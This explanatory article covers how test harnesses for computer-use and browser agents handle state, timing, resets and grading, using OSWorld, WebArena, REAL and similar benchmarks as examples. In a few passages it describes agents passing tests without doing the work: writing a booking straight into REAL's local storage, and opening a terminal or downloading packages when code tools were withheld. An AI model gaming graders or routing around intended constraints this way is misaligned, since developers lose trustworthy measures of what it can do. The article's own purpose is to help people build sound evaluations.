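# Evaluating computer-use and browser agents: what a test harness must cover beyond tool calls

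## How agents that use screens and sound differ from agents that call tools

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. A browser agent does this only inside a web browser, and may also read the page's underlying structure. The more familiar tool-calling agent outputs the name of a function to run and its arguments, then receives text back. Some newer agents also listen and speak, or watch video.

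Developers test all of these with a test harness, software that sets up the task and runs the agent. Setting up the task means preparing the instructions and the environment (the machine, website or database that the agent will act on). The harness also records the run as a trajectory, a step-by-step log of what the agent observed and did, and scores the run with a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person. These four jobs are fairly easy for a tool-calling agent, mostly because everything the agent works with is text and is in one place.

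### A test made of text

*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. Its retail tasks come from an older test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The agent handles customer service for an online shop whose database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. It has six functions for reading the database and seven for changing it, plus a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees.

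Setting up a run means loading the database and the script. During the run, the two models exchange messages, and the agent calls functions when it needs them. Only one party acts per turn, so nothing in the shop changes while the agent decides what to do next. A text agent can think silently for as long as it needs, but an agent in *τ-Voice*, the spoken version of the test, cannot (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026). The recording is the list of messages and calls.

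To score a retail run, the harness compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task asked for. The database comparison is an end-state check, so an agent may look up two orders or ten, as long as the right record changes and no others do. This only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' scripts until they could find no ambiguity, and ran every retail task at least 40 times with one model to find suspicious tasks. They acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it makes the right change without first asking the customer, which breaks the shop's policy.

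### One address change, done twice

Suppose a customer wants an order sent to a different address. In the retail test, the agent first identifies the customer by email or by name and zip code. It looks up the order and checks that its status is "pending", since the policy allows no changes to other orders. It states the new address and waits for the customer to say yes. Then it makes one call to `modify_pending_order_address` with the order number and the new address.

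The address is a few short text fields in the order record, and the functions that edit the database are deterministic, so the same call on the same record always has the same effect. If something is wrong, the function returns a plain-text error message. The end-state check also works when the agent should refuse a request. One sample order that Yao and colleagues print has the status "processed", so the agent should refuse the change and leave the database as it was.

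Now the same change through a form. IBM's *Changing order address*, a help page for shop staff, gives the procedure in one real order system. It is a guide for people and not a benchmark, but a computer-use agent would face the same screens:

1. Search for the order and open its summary.
2. Click Edit, then click a small icon beside the address in the bottom-left panel. A new window opens.
3. Change the address fields and click OK. The order screen now displays the new address.
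4. Click Save. This is the click that stores the address.

Each line takes more work than it seems to. The agent has to find the icon in the pixels, estimate its position, move the pointer there, and look again to see whether the window opened. It has to find the right field and clear the old street name before typing, or it may end up with both. Step 3 is the trickiest, and it involves a halfway state that the function call doesn't have. After the agent clicks OK, the screen looks just as it would if the job were done, but the stored order still has the old address. An agent that stops there has failed, and a grader that looks only at the last screenshot could easily pass it.

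Editing a form can also start processes behind the screen. In IBM's description of a related form, which changes the delivery method, entering a new address makes the system validate it, check that the product is available, hold the edit as a pending change, ask the user to confirm in some cases, and refresh the screen. Other systems open additional windows. Oracle's *View Order History Detail* describes one that shows the old address on the left and the new one on the right, with the differences in red. The agent therefore has to wait for an unknown length of time, notice a window it did not ask for, and work out whether that window only confirms the change or requires an answer.

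### State, timing and nondeterminism

State is everything in the environment that can affect the task or its score. In the retail test, that is a database and a conversation. When the agent uses the form, state includes the address in the text box, on the order screen and in the stored order, which may not match. It also includes the login, other open windows and any unfinished edit from an earlier run.

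The agent sees only part of the computer's state. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer at time *t* as being in a state *s*ₜ, of which the agent receives a partial view, the observation *o*ₜ. A screenshot might show just the application in front, while the state includes every running process. A grader also has to check more than the screen. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of confirming that an order exists in the system behind a shop's website, and not just that a confirmation page came up.

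Hidden state also makes setup harder. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts the environment's starting state, including its files and caches, as part of the test's input. Resetting the retail shop means reloading some data. To reset a whole computer, the harness usually has to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the machine, before each run. If it skips this, an edit left over from the previous agent can turn the next run into a different task.

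Timing is the second difficulty. The form keeps working while the model generates its next action, and the address check may take half a second or five. If the agent looks too early, it sees the old address and may reasonably conclude that its click missed and repeat everything. According to Sager and colleagues, research on these agents commonly assumes that nothing changes between actions, so agents usually take a screenshot only after each action. They give the arrival of a new email as a counterexample. Timing matters even more with speech and video, because a moment the agent missed may not come back. The harness builder has to decide whether the environment pauses for the model, because that choice changes what the test measures.

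Runs can also differ even when they start from the same task and settings (nondeterminism), partly because language models vary from run to run. In the retail test, only what the two models write can vary, because the database functions always behave the same way. Barres and colleagues also ran each task four times with the models' temperature at 0, the setting that makes output most repeatable. A website can make two runs differ before the model does anything differently, because the server is slow, a pop-up appears on one visit and not the next, or the layout has changed since someone wrote the task (called drift).

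If an agent's score falls by three points after an update, its developers want to know whether the model got worse or the website got slower. Repeating the test gives an estimate of how much the score varies. Yao and colleagues' pass^k, the chance that *k* runs of a task all succeed, is one way to report that variation, but it does not separate the causes. Developers also cannot tell the three problems apart afterwards if the harness records only passes and failures. For example, a screenshot taken too early is a timing fault, but in a table of final scores it looks like random variation.

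### What the agent sees and what it can do

How bad these problems are depends partly on how the agent receives its environment. WebArena, a set of copied websites for testing browser agents, can present a page in three ways. A screenshot works for nearly any program with a window, but it contains only pixels, so the agent has to find everything visually. The DOM tree is the browser's nested list of everything on the page, with exact text and a lot of clutter. The accessibility tree is a shorter text description of buttons, links and fields, made for assistive software such as screen readers.

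None of the three is best everywhere. Text descriptions tend to be consistent on the web and on Android phones, but Sager and colleagues found the Windows equivalent often incomplete. Efficiency also depends on the task. Anthropic found it more efficient for its model Claude to extract the text when summarising a Wikipedia article, but to use screenshots when shopping for a laptop case on Amazon, where the full page structure is very long.

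Sound and video are streams, so there is no single page to capture. Video reaches a model as separate frames, so the model misses anything that happens between them. Audio has no built-in turns, so the caller may start talking while the agent is still speaking.

The basic screen actions are clicking, dragging, scrolling, pressing keys and typing. Clicking requires turning an intention like "press the submit button" into a pair of screen coordinates, which researchers call grounding. Even the format of the coordinates can change a score. Dragging is harder than clicking because the mouse button has to stay down throughout the movement. Some agents avoid coordinates by naming an element from the page structure or by writing code. Voice agents act by speaking, which takes time and can't be undone.

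*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that did the same WebArena tasks by browsing, by querying the site directly, or by a mixture of the two. One task asked how many changes a certain user had made to a software project. The browsing agent logged in, found the list and scrolled until it had used up its 15 steps, then answered zero, although the relevant entries were further down. An agent that could query the site directly needed three lines of code. Over the whole benchmark, browsing alone succeeded on 14.8% of tasks, direct queries on 29.2% and a mixture on 38.9%. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the tasks stayed the same while the means of access changed.

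Another layer, also called a harness, sits between the model and the computer. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which is the test harness described above, from the agent harness, which lets a model act as an agent. For a computer-use agent, the agent harness takes the screenshots and may shrink them, defines the available actions, and sets how many earlier screens the model receives. In the form example, it might also set the pause between the click on OK and the next screenshot. The same model could therefore pass with one agent harness and fail with another. Anthropic holds that any test of "an agent" tests the model and its agent harness together. This seems right, and it means that a score for the model alone is hard to interpret without a description of the agent harness.

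### Text tests go wrong too

Text tests, like screen tests, contain errors, as τ-bench and its successor show. Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed retail runs and traced four to typos or ambiguities in their own instructions. Barres and colleagues had people check the simulated customer and found errors in 40% of retail conversations. In 12% of conversations, the error made the task impossible. The 12% figure is rough because it comes from six of 50 conversations, with a 2025 model playing the customer. If it held across the test, a flawless agent would still fail about one retail task in eight.

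The airline tasks were worse. Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the original version's 50 tasks on its *Benchmark* page. These include wrong answer keys, answers that contradict the airline's own policy, and dates that have passed, which is a form of drift that can occur even in a test without a website. There are also false negatives, which are good runs that the grader marks as failures. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a τ²-bench flight task and got the customer a better result than the official one, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

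Sierra, the company behind these tests, included corrections from users in its 2026 release, τ³-bench. These corrections matter more now than they did in 2024 because frontier models routinely pass over 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to Sierra. As models make fewer real mistakes, faulty tasks account for a larger share of the failures.

Coding tests have similar trouble. *Veritas* (2026), a study of graders for agent tasks, ran the official solutions to 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and 22 of them failed their own tests in the researchers' environment. These failures came from how the environment was set up, so the state of the machine can decide a result even when no screen is involved, though this doesn't mean all 22 tasks are faulty. The researchers also repeated the check on 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs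 to real software, and two gave different verdicts.

The difference is partly one of degree, but a text harness does have more control. It can reload its entire environment from a file and pause time freely. A harness for screens or sound has to build that control, or do without it and measure the consequences.

Agents are also becoming harder to sort into these two types. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) added tool calls to a desktop test and found that most models succeeded more often and in fewer steps. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a test for agents that combine the screen with the command line, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, spent 49.5% of its calls looking at the screen and 23.4% acting on it. The rest went to other work, such as reading and editing files and running programs. A log of only screenshots and clicks would miss much of that work.

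## OSWorld: testing agents on a full desktop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a complete computer running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, with real applications and a live internet connection. Its 369 tasks use ordinary software: the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program, the VLC media player, the GIMP image editor, the VS Code code editor, and the free LibreOffice office programs. About a quarter of the tasks need more than one application. Another 30 are deliberately impossible, because real users also ask for features that don't exist, and the agent must declare these tasks infeasible.

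Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the tasks. Much of that time went into things the agent never sees. Each starting state took about an hour to prepare, and each grader took about two hours to write and test.

### One task from start to score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld, quotes a typical task in which the agent has to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 of an open spreadsheet with the value from the cell above it.

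The task runs on a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software on a host machine. A configuration file sets out what the harness does before and after the agent's part:

1. The harness reverts the virtual machine to the snapshot named in the file.
2. It downloads the spreadsheet to the host, copies it into the virtual machine and opens it in LibreOffice Calc. Some tasks need further setup commands at this point, such as resizing a window or moving a presentation to page five.
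3. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of the whole screen, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Some agents also receive the accessibility tree.
4. The agent replies with a little Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys, for example a click at the point (300, 540). The harness runs the code in the virtual machine and returns a new screenshot.
5. This repeats until the agent outputs DONE or FAIL, or runs out of steps. The agent can also output WAIT if something is still loading.
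6. The harness does some post-processing, such as bringing a window to the front or saving the file. It then copies the spreadsheet back to the host, where a grader typically compares it with a reference copy or checks particular cells and settings.

The score is usually 0 or 1, though some graders give partial credit. On an impossible task, the agent scores 1 for answering FAIL.

Saving the file in step 6 can affect whether an agent passes. If OSWorld's configuration saves the file after the run, an agent that forgot to save can still pass, whereas an agent that stopped before clicking Save in IBM's order form failed.

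Xie and colleagues build 302 different starting states by running setup commands on shared snapshots. A separate snapshot for every task would have made setup simpler, but each one takes up gigabytes. With shared snapshots, a task's starting state depends on commands that can go wrong.

OSWorld's graders vary as much as its tasks, with 134 different checking functions. To check whether the agent deleted Amazon's cookies, the harness reads Chrome's cookie data. If the agent should write an email without sending it, the harness looks for the text in the accessibility tree of the open window. For answers that change over time, such as a paper's citation count, the grader fetches the current value when it runs. These are all end-state checks, and they cover only what they were written to inspect. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they found no efficient way to detect side effects, so an agent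 that fills the right cells and also deletes an unrelated file would probably pass.

The graders also depend on the machine's setup. OSWorld's *Server setup* guide specifies exact software versions, partly because some graders read settings from fixed locations. It recommends turning off automatic updates and various pop-ups, including Chrome's password prompt on first launch. The harness inspects Chrome through a debugging connection, which Chrome opens only when it starts with a special option. If an agent closed Chrome and reopened it from its icon, as a user normally might, the harness would lose the connection. The guide's fix is to add the option to the icon's launch command.

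### What broke by July 2025

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the test in April 2024. Users still reported about 300 problems in the next 15 months, according to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). About ten people worked for roughly two months on the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified.

Many of the problems came from the live web. Speedtest.net removed an export button that one task depended on. The car rental site Budget.com added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out, and other sites blocked the test machines' network addresses. Booking tasks stopped working as their dates passed or places became unavailable. The team also kept the harness's own files on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people ran the test.

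Other tasks had been faulty from the start. One asks the agent to join two data files without specifying what to do with the second file's header row. Another asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. The agent could reasonably include or skip that line, but the original grader accepted only one of these choices. The team had marked a third task, changing VS Code's background, as impossible, but models did it by installing an extension.

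XLANG Lab mostly repaired the graders and tried not to change the instructions, so that old and new scores would stay comparable. When a task has several valid answers, the new graders accept any of them. Some now check a page's address instead of its underlying code, which changes more often. For blocked sites, the team routed traffic through other network addresses or switched to a similar site, such as Ticketek in place of SeatGeek. It also extended booking windows from four months to eight or more and labelled the tasks most likely to change again.

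Old and new scores probably aren't comparable, though. Epoch AI found that the July 2025 release changed most task instructions as well as the graders, and that about 10% more of the instructions have changed since. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores go up without any improvement in the models. XLANG Lab also found that some teams had run their own edited copies of the tasks, sometimes to get higher scores. Teams that want a verified result now normally have to let the lab run their agent.

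### Eight presses of the down key

Some of the repairs concerned timing, and one case is worth following in detail. The task asks the agent to copy a picture from the desktop to wherever the cursor is in an open document. The cursor therefore has to start in a known place, and the setup puts it on the ninth line with this command:

`pyautogui.press("down", presses=8, interval=0.01)`

This presses the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. It works only if LibreOffice Writer has finished loading, the document is open and the cursor is on the first line.

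The command that opened the document told Writer to start and returned immediately, without waiting for the document to load, so the key presses could arrive too early. On a fast machine, the document usually loads first. On a slow one, the keys arrive while Writer is still starting, so they never reach the document and the cursor stays on line one. If the document appears partway through the key presses, the cursor could end up on line four.

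The agent cannot notice this. Its first screenshot shows an open document with the cursor on line one, so it puts the picture there, as instructed. If the grader compares the document with a reference that has the picture on line nine, it marks a correct run as a failure. The trajectory would show sensible actions and no error message. The same model could also score lower on a slower computer, and XLANG Lab observed that results varied with machine speed. It reports setup failures of this kind in multiple tasks, without giving a number.

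To fix the problem, the team changed the command for opening files into a blocking call, which returns only when the operation has finished. It also adjusted the delays between setup actions, over several rounds, for the types of cloud machine it was using. The blocking call is the better solution because it waits as long as the operation takes. A tuned delay is a guess about how long something will take on one type of machine, and someone has to retune it when the machine changes.

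Neither repair confirms that the cursor reached line nine. A harness could check this before handing over to the agent and discard the run if the check fails. OS-Omni, a newer test that covers several operating systems, verifies the starting state this way for the applications its authors built.

### Fifty machines at once

OSWorld originally ran on users' own computers, and a full evaluation could take more than ten hours. In summer 2024, the team packaged the virtual machines so that one server could run 8 or 16 at once. Since the 2025 repair, the harness can run up to 50 at once on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and a full evaluation takes under an hour, according to OSWorld's project page. Teams can also compare results more easily when they rent the same type of machine.

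The move caused new problems, starting with slow first boots. When AWS creates a machine from a stored image, it loads parts of the disk only when a program first needs them. LibreOffice therefore took a minute to open on its first launch, so a setup delay of a few seconds was too short. The team cut the image from 50 to 25 gigabytes and adjusted the speed of the disks.

Missing fonts were another problem. If a slide uses a font that the machine doesn't have, LibreOffice substitutes another, which can change the layout regardless of what the agent does. XLANG Lab now installs all the fonts that the document and presentation tasks need.

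Cloud servers also usually have no sound card or monitor. The team set VLC to send its sound to a dummy audio device, which discards it, so that the player can run normally. The setup guide includes a dummy video driver for the same reason. Discarding the sound doesn't affect OSWorld's agents, because they work from screenshots and text and receive no audio.

### How much of a score is interface skill

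Epoch AI reviewed a post-repair version of OSWorld. One of the review's two authors classified all 361 tasks by hand (the original 369 minus eight that need Google Drive), and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. The published percentages, which reflect how often the two agreed, are careful estimates based on judgement.

About 15% of OSWorld's tasks can be done with only a terminal. Some are terminal tasks by design, like force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. Others, like installing a VS Code extension, can be done with either several clicks or one typed command.

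In a further 30% of tasks, including the spreadsheet task, scripts can replace much of the clicking. Once the agent finds out which file is open, it can fill the cells with a short Python script. A user who only wants the cells filled would probably be happy with this. But it is weak evidence that the agent could have done the job by clicking, which matters for software that has no convenient files to edit.

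Taking away the agent's code tool doesn't fully solve this, because an agent with a keyboard can open a terminal and type. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download Python packages for editing spreadsheets in a setup without a code tool. OS-Omni has agents write their actions in Python but allows only mouse and keyboard commands and pauses, so the code can't edit files directly. An agent could presumably still open a terminal on the screen.

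*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models both a desktop and a command shell. Claude models often used the shell to bypass the applications. Agents used to working only through the screen tended to look up an answer in the shell and stop, without carrying out the steps the user asked for. The researchers therefore gave the OpenAI and Qwen agents a short hint about using both tools. Shell access doesn't always help. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, dropped from 20.2% to 7.0% on the test's partial-credit score when it had a shell as well as the desktop.

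Agents sometimes fail OSWorld tasks because of errors in the tasks themselves. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which it considers a normal rate for an AI benchmark. In one task, the agent has to find rental cars for the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires a time of noon on both days, which the instruction never mentions. In another, the instruction is to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, but the grader is too lenient and accepts any smaller zoom level, even an unreadable 10%.

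Another roughly 10% of tasks rely on live web data. A hotel search on TripAdvisor, for instance, has a grader that looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable. (Some tasks may have both problems, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.)

Many of the remaining instructions are ambiguous but not broken. One is to align text boxes on three slides, and the two reviewers disagreed on whether it was fair. One reviewer thought it could mean either moving the boxes or moving the text inside them. An agent that guesses wrong fails for a reason that has little to do with operating the software.

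### The scores in 2026

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results as of 7 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and its Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, both without a separate channel for running code. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also write code, had the highest score, at 90.2%. The top score was 12.2% in April 2024 and about 61% in summer 2025.

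The human score of 72.4% in the original study is a weak reference point for today's agents, because it came from computer science students who had not used the software before, and many of the tasks have changed since.

Epoch AI's percentages allow a rough estimate of how much interface skill a score requires. Scripts can do all or much of the work in about 45% of the tasks. An agent that solved all of these would score 45%, a respectable result in mid-2025, almost entirely by scripting. To score 86%, it would need another 41 points from the 55% of tasks that require the interface, so it would have to solve about three-quarters of them. The real figure could be somewhat lower, because some graders are lenient and an agent can pass an impossible task just by saying that it is impossible. Still, the terminal shortcuts cast much less doubt on the best 2026 scores than on the scores of a year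 earlier.

Faulty tasks, however, matter more at scores this high, as they do in τ²-bench. The gap between 86.0% and 90.2% is about 15 tasks, while Epoch AI's estimate implies around 36 seriously faulty ones. Some faulty tasks are too easy to pass, so 90% isn't a strict ceiling. But the ranking at the top could depend on which faulty tasks each system happened to pass.

Most leaderboard entries also come from a single run, so their listed standard deviation of 0.0 doesn't show that the results are consistent. Scores also depend heavily on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with 100, so a score is hard to interpret without its step limit. In June 2026, the team released a successor, OSWorld 2.0.

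### Resetting other operating systems

OSWorld's main tasks all run on Ubuntu. Licensing is one reason, since users have to activate Windows themselves and can't legally install macOS on non-Apple computers. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) extended the approach to other systems. It has 48 tasks each for Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, plus 12 in which the agent uses a desktop and an Android phone together. Its tasks are also longer than OSWorld's, taking people about 68 steps on average.

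The table shows how the harness resets each system, the highest success rate any model reached on it, and the human success rate, all from Shen and colleagues.

| System | How the harness resets it | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Ubuntu) | Reverts the virtual machine to a clean snapshot | 95.8% | 74.6% |
| Windows | Restores a master copy of the virtual machine's storage | 66.7% | 78.4% |
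| macOS | Clones a baseline virtual machine | 54.2% | 79.8% |
| iOS | Clones a prepared simulator, a software version of the device | 41.7% | 75.2% |
| Android | Resets an emulated phone and loads app data through debugging commands | 81.3% | 72.6% |

These methods don't all restore the same things. A full snapshot can bring back a machine with its programs already running. A copy of the storage holds only files, so the harness has to start the system and reopen the applications, and either step could cause a setup race. If the Android method resets apps and settings one at a time, changes to any it misses could carry over into the next run.

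On every system, the harness then adds the files and records for the task and arranges the applications, much as OSWorld does.

A similar race occurs at the end of a run, because applications don't always save their data immediately. A grader that checks too soon can miss a change the agent made correctly. Some of the iOS graders therefore check repeatedly for a short time, and for the web applications the harness forces Chrome to write its data to disk before grading.

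The models' results vary far more between systems than people's do. Shen and colleagues attribute this to agents struggling with each platform's conventions, such as the rotating wheels for choosing a date on a phone. That is plausible, and a gap of more than 33 points on iOS is too large to come from a few tasks, since each is worth about two points. But the tasks and the software that carries out the agent's actions also differ between systems, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the models.

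### What a snapshot cannot restore

A snapshot covers only the virtual machine. If the agent deletes a file from an online account, reverting to the snapshot doesn't restore it, because the file was stored on an external server.

For OSWorld's eight Google Drive tasks, the documentation asks each team to register its own blank Google account, because two teams sharing an account could reset or overwrite each other's work during a run. Logging in is also unreliable. Google may ask for a phone code when the account appears on a new device or network address, and it sometimes refuses the login until someone resets the password on the original device. The documentation offers no permanent solution beyond not changing devices or addresses often, which is difficult when the test runs on dozens of rented machines. Teams may leave these tasks out, so some OSWorld scores are out of 369 and others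 out of 361.

Dates are also a problem. A harness could set a restored machine's clock back to the day of its snapshot, but the websites it visits would still use today's date. A task about "next weekend" therefore refers to different dates each week, and hotel prices and room availability change with them.

One solution is to replace outside services with applications that run inside the machine. Shen and colleagues built 18 applications for OS-Omni, including a bank, a shop and a travel site, and 180 of the 300 tasks use them. The harness reloads their accounts and records from fixed data before each task. Applications that depend on the date use a fixed one, which for the bank is 1 June 2026. Jang and colleagues did something similar with 17 web applications, all logged in as the same fictional person, and a snapshot resets everything between tasks.

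Owning the applications also makes grading easier. OS-Omni's applications log important events, such as each transfer or order, so the grader can detect repeated actions. One agent sent the same bank transfer twice. Another made five travel bookings, but one was a duplicate and a booking the user had asked for was missing.

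## WebArena and REAL: testing agents on copies of websites

Developers of browser tests were already hosting their own websites and sending agents there in 2023, as OS-Omni does with its bank and shop. WebArena, a well-known example from Carnegie Mellon University, uses this approach to avoid the CAPTCHAs and unpredictable content changes that make results from live sites hard to compare.

On a copy of a website, the tester can keep the content fixed and undo whatever the agent did. The grader can also inspect data that the page doesn't show. For example, outsiders can't search Amazon's order database, but a tester with a private shop can search its database to check whether the agent placed an order, and the order costs nothing.

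### WebArena's sites and its three checks

WebArena imitates popular websites with open-source software of the same kind, filled with data from the real sites. The shop has about 90,000 products, and the forum has 127,390 posts. For GitLab, a site where programmers share and review code, WebArena runs the actual GitLab software with 300 projects. The other sites are the shop's administration pages, a map of the northeastern United States and a copy of the English Wikipedia from May 2023.

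The agent starts out logged in. In the shop, it acts for a customer with more than 35 past orders, so a task can ask when "I" last bought shampoo. There are 812 tasks, made from 241 templates with different details filled in, and three ways to check them:

- For a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. To find the customer with the most cancellations, the agent has to answer "Samantha Jones". Some tasks require an exact match, some only require certain words, and for the rest GPT-4 judges whether the two answers mean the same.
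- If the agent has to find a page, such as the list of code changes waiting for the user's review, the grader checks the browser's final address.
- If the agent has to change something, the grader looks at the page or the database. One task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The grader finds the latest post and checks that it is in the New York section and contains "a car in NYC".

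Checks for certain words are easy to fool. A post announcing that nobody needs a car in NYC would pass, and so could an agent that listed every customer when asked about one. The model judge agreed with a human check on 39 of 40 examples.

Some WebArena tasks are impossible, and the right answer is "N/A". When GPT-4's instructions said it could answer this way, it did so on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. Deleting that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, the best result at launch.

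*WebArena Verified* (2025) kept the sites and re-examined all 812 tasks. It compares answers by type, so a date or a price should pass in any usual format. The agent must reply in a fixed structure with a status code, which separates a wrong answer from a report that the task was impossible. For tasks that change something, the graders check the data on the server. On the one agent tested, these repairs reduced false negatives by about 11%. Results also include averages by template, so a template with many variants doesn't count for more than one with few.

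The new version has no model judge. Its graders can also work from recorded network traffic, without the websites running, according to ServiceNow's documentation, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*. A tester who finds a faulty check could therefore correct it and regrade the old runs.

Steel, a company that sells browser services, lists 74.3% as the best WebArena score in its *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, from an agent called WebTactix. Five computer science students scored 78.24% on a sample of the original tasks. Copied sites can still be hard for agents. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the best agent tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, with some tasks involving sound and video.

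### REAL: replicas that store their state in the browser

In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built replicas of 11 well-known sites and put them on the public web, so testers have nothing to install. Omnizon imitates Amazon, Staynb imitates Airbnb, and Udriver imitates Uber. All prices, messages and dates are fixed.

The replica saves each user's changes in local storage, a small data store that each browser keeps for each website, rather than on a shared server. Many people can therefore use the same replica at once. For example, two agents shopping on Omnizon in separate browsers have separate carts.

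Testers control a replica through special web addresses. At any point in the run, adding `/finish` to the site's address shows everything that has changed since the start. Adding `/clear` resets the site. When the agent is done, it goes to `/submit`, which captures its answer and the final state.

One of the 112 tasks is to book the last place the user stayed at in London with a rating of at least 4.5 stars, for 12 to 14 December, and to send the landlord a message mentioning the earlier stay. A program grades actions like these by comparing local storage before and after the run, and every specified value must match exactly. When the task is to find information, a model judge compares the agent's answer with a rubric, a short list of what a correct answer must contain. The agent must pass both checks on tasks that combine the two.

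Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) chose REAL's model judge for *WAREX*, their study of how agents cope with website faults, because they considered it more accurate than the programmatic storage check. They give no figures, but exact matching could easily reject a correct result when a task has several valid outcomes. The storage check is also insecure in principle, because REAL allows agents to run their own code inside the page. An agent could write a booking into local storage without making one.

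When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of the tasks. People completed 96.42% with a limit of three minutes per task. A later table from Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.7% and GPT-5 at 61.8%.

It's unclear how much of the rise from 41% to 75% comes from better models. The same table has four entries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranging from 33.9% to 71.8%. Two of them have almost the same label but are 31 points apart, which suggests that they covered different tasks or used different agent harnesses. Some entries lack results for some of the table's 233 tasks, and REAL's current harness, AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*, comes with two versions of the task set. The best-known models in the table date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

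### Same state, same action, same next state

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, took determinism further than WebArena or REAL. Their test, WebStep, has ten websites with 180 tasks each, 1,800 in total. Behind each website is a formal model that lists its possible states and actions, with one rule for what happens next:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the agent's action, and *T* is a fixed function, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. When the agent clicks a button, the page passes the click to this model, which computes the new state. The website redraws the page from that state.

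The content is fixed too. Each task has a seed, a number that a program uses to generate random-looking data. The same seed always produces the same products, messages and user profiles. The program creates exactly one item that meets all the task's conditions. In many tasks, it also adds near matches that look right in a list of results but have, for example, the wrong seller on their detail page.

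Because the states are exact, the researchers can compare a successful and a failed run of the same task and find the last state they shared. The failed run went wrong at its next action. In one task, the agent has to find a message from Finley Clark and react with a fire emoji. One agent never found the message and another found it but chose the wrong emoji, and an end-state check would give both a zero.

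Final scores for a whole test can hide this kind of difference. Two small agents, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, scored 37.1% and 34.4% overall. UI-TARS found the right item more often (49.2% against 43.3%), but GUI-Owl finished the task more often once it had found the item (78.6% against 73.9%). Much larger models did better at both, and the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% and 82.7% overall.

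These scores are somewhat generous because WebStep passes an agent that reaches the right item with enough information to act, even if it never takes the final action. By that standard, an agent could pass a test on IBM's order form without clicking Save.

WebStep's fixed rules and seeds remove randomness from the websites, but the models' behavior can still vary. Chung and colleagues set three open models to temperature 0 and ran a fourth at 0.7, following its developers' setup. The OpenAI and Claude agents run on the companies' servers, where the same input may not always produce the same output. The researchers saw little variation between repeated runs of these two agents, but they don't say how much. A single different click can put two runs in different states, and they may never return to the same one.

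The seed also doesn't control timing. WebStep waits briefly after each action so the page can finish drawing, but that pause could be too short on a slow computer, as could OSWorld's tuned delays.

When an updated agent scores three points lower on a copy of a website, its developer can rule out changes in the site's content or behaviour as the cause, which is very hard to do on a live site.

### The item left in the cart

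Fixed content is not much use unless the site is reset between runs. Suppose an agent adds a phone case to the cart in WebArena's shop. The next task is to add a lamp, and the grader passes it only if the cart contains just a lamp. Both runs use the same customer account, so without a reset the cart holds both items, and the grader fails the second run even though the agent did everything right.

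Conversely, if the second task also asks for the phone case, an agent that does nothing will pass. After a run that orders shampoo, the stored answer to "When was the last time I bought shampoo" is also out of date. The scores then depend on the order in which the harness runs the tasks.

To prevent this, WebArena packages each site with its data in a Docker container, which runs separately from other software on the machine. To reset a site, the harness deletes the used container and starts a new one from the original package. Each reset takes between a few seconds and a minute. At a minute each, resetting before each of the 812 tasks would add about 13.5 hours.

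WebArena notes that many tasks only involve reading, so they don't need a reset afterwards. Skipping the reset saves time, but it assumes that agents do only what the task asks. An agent asked to look up a price might click "Add to Cart" by mistake.

Agents that use the same site at the same time can also reset or overwrite each other's work, as teams sharing a Google account could in OSWorld. Separate accounts would give each agent its own cart, but the latest post on the forum might still be another agent's. The safest solution is a separate copy of the site for every run, although this needs more memory and storage. *WebArena-Pro* runs each task in isolation and can still run many in parallel.

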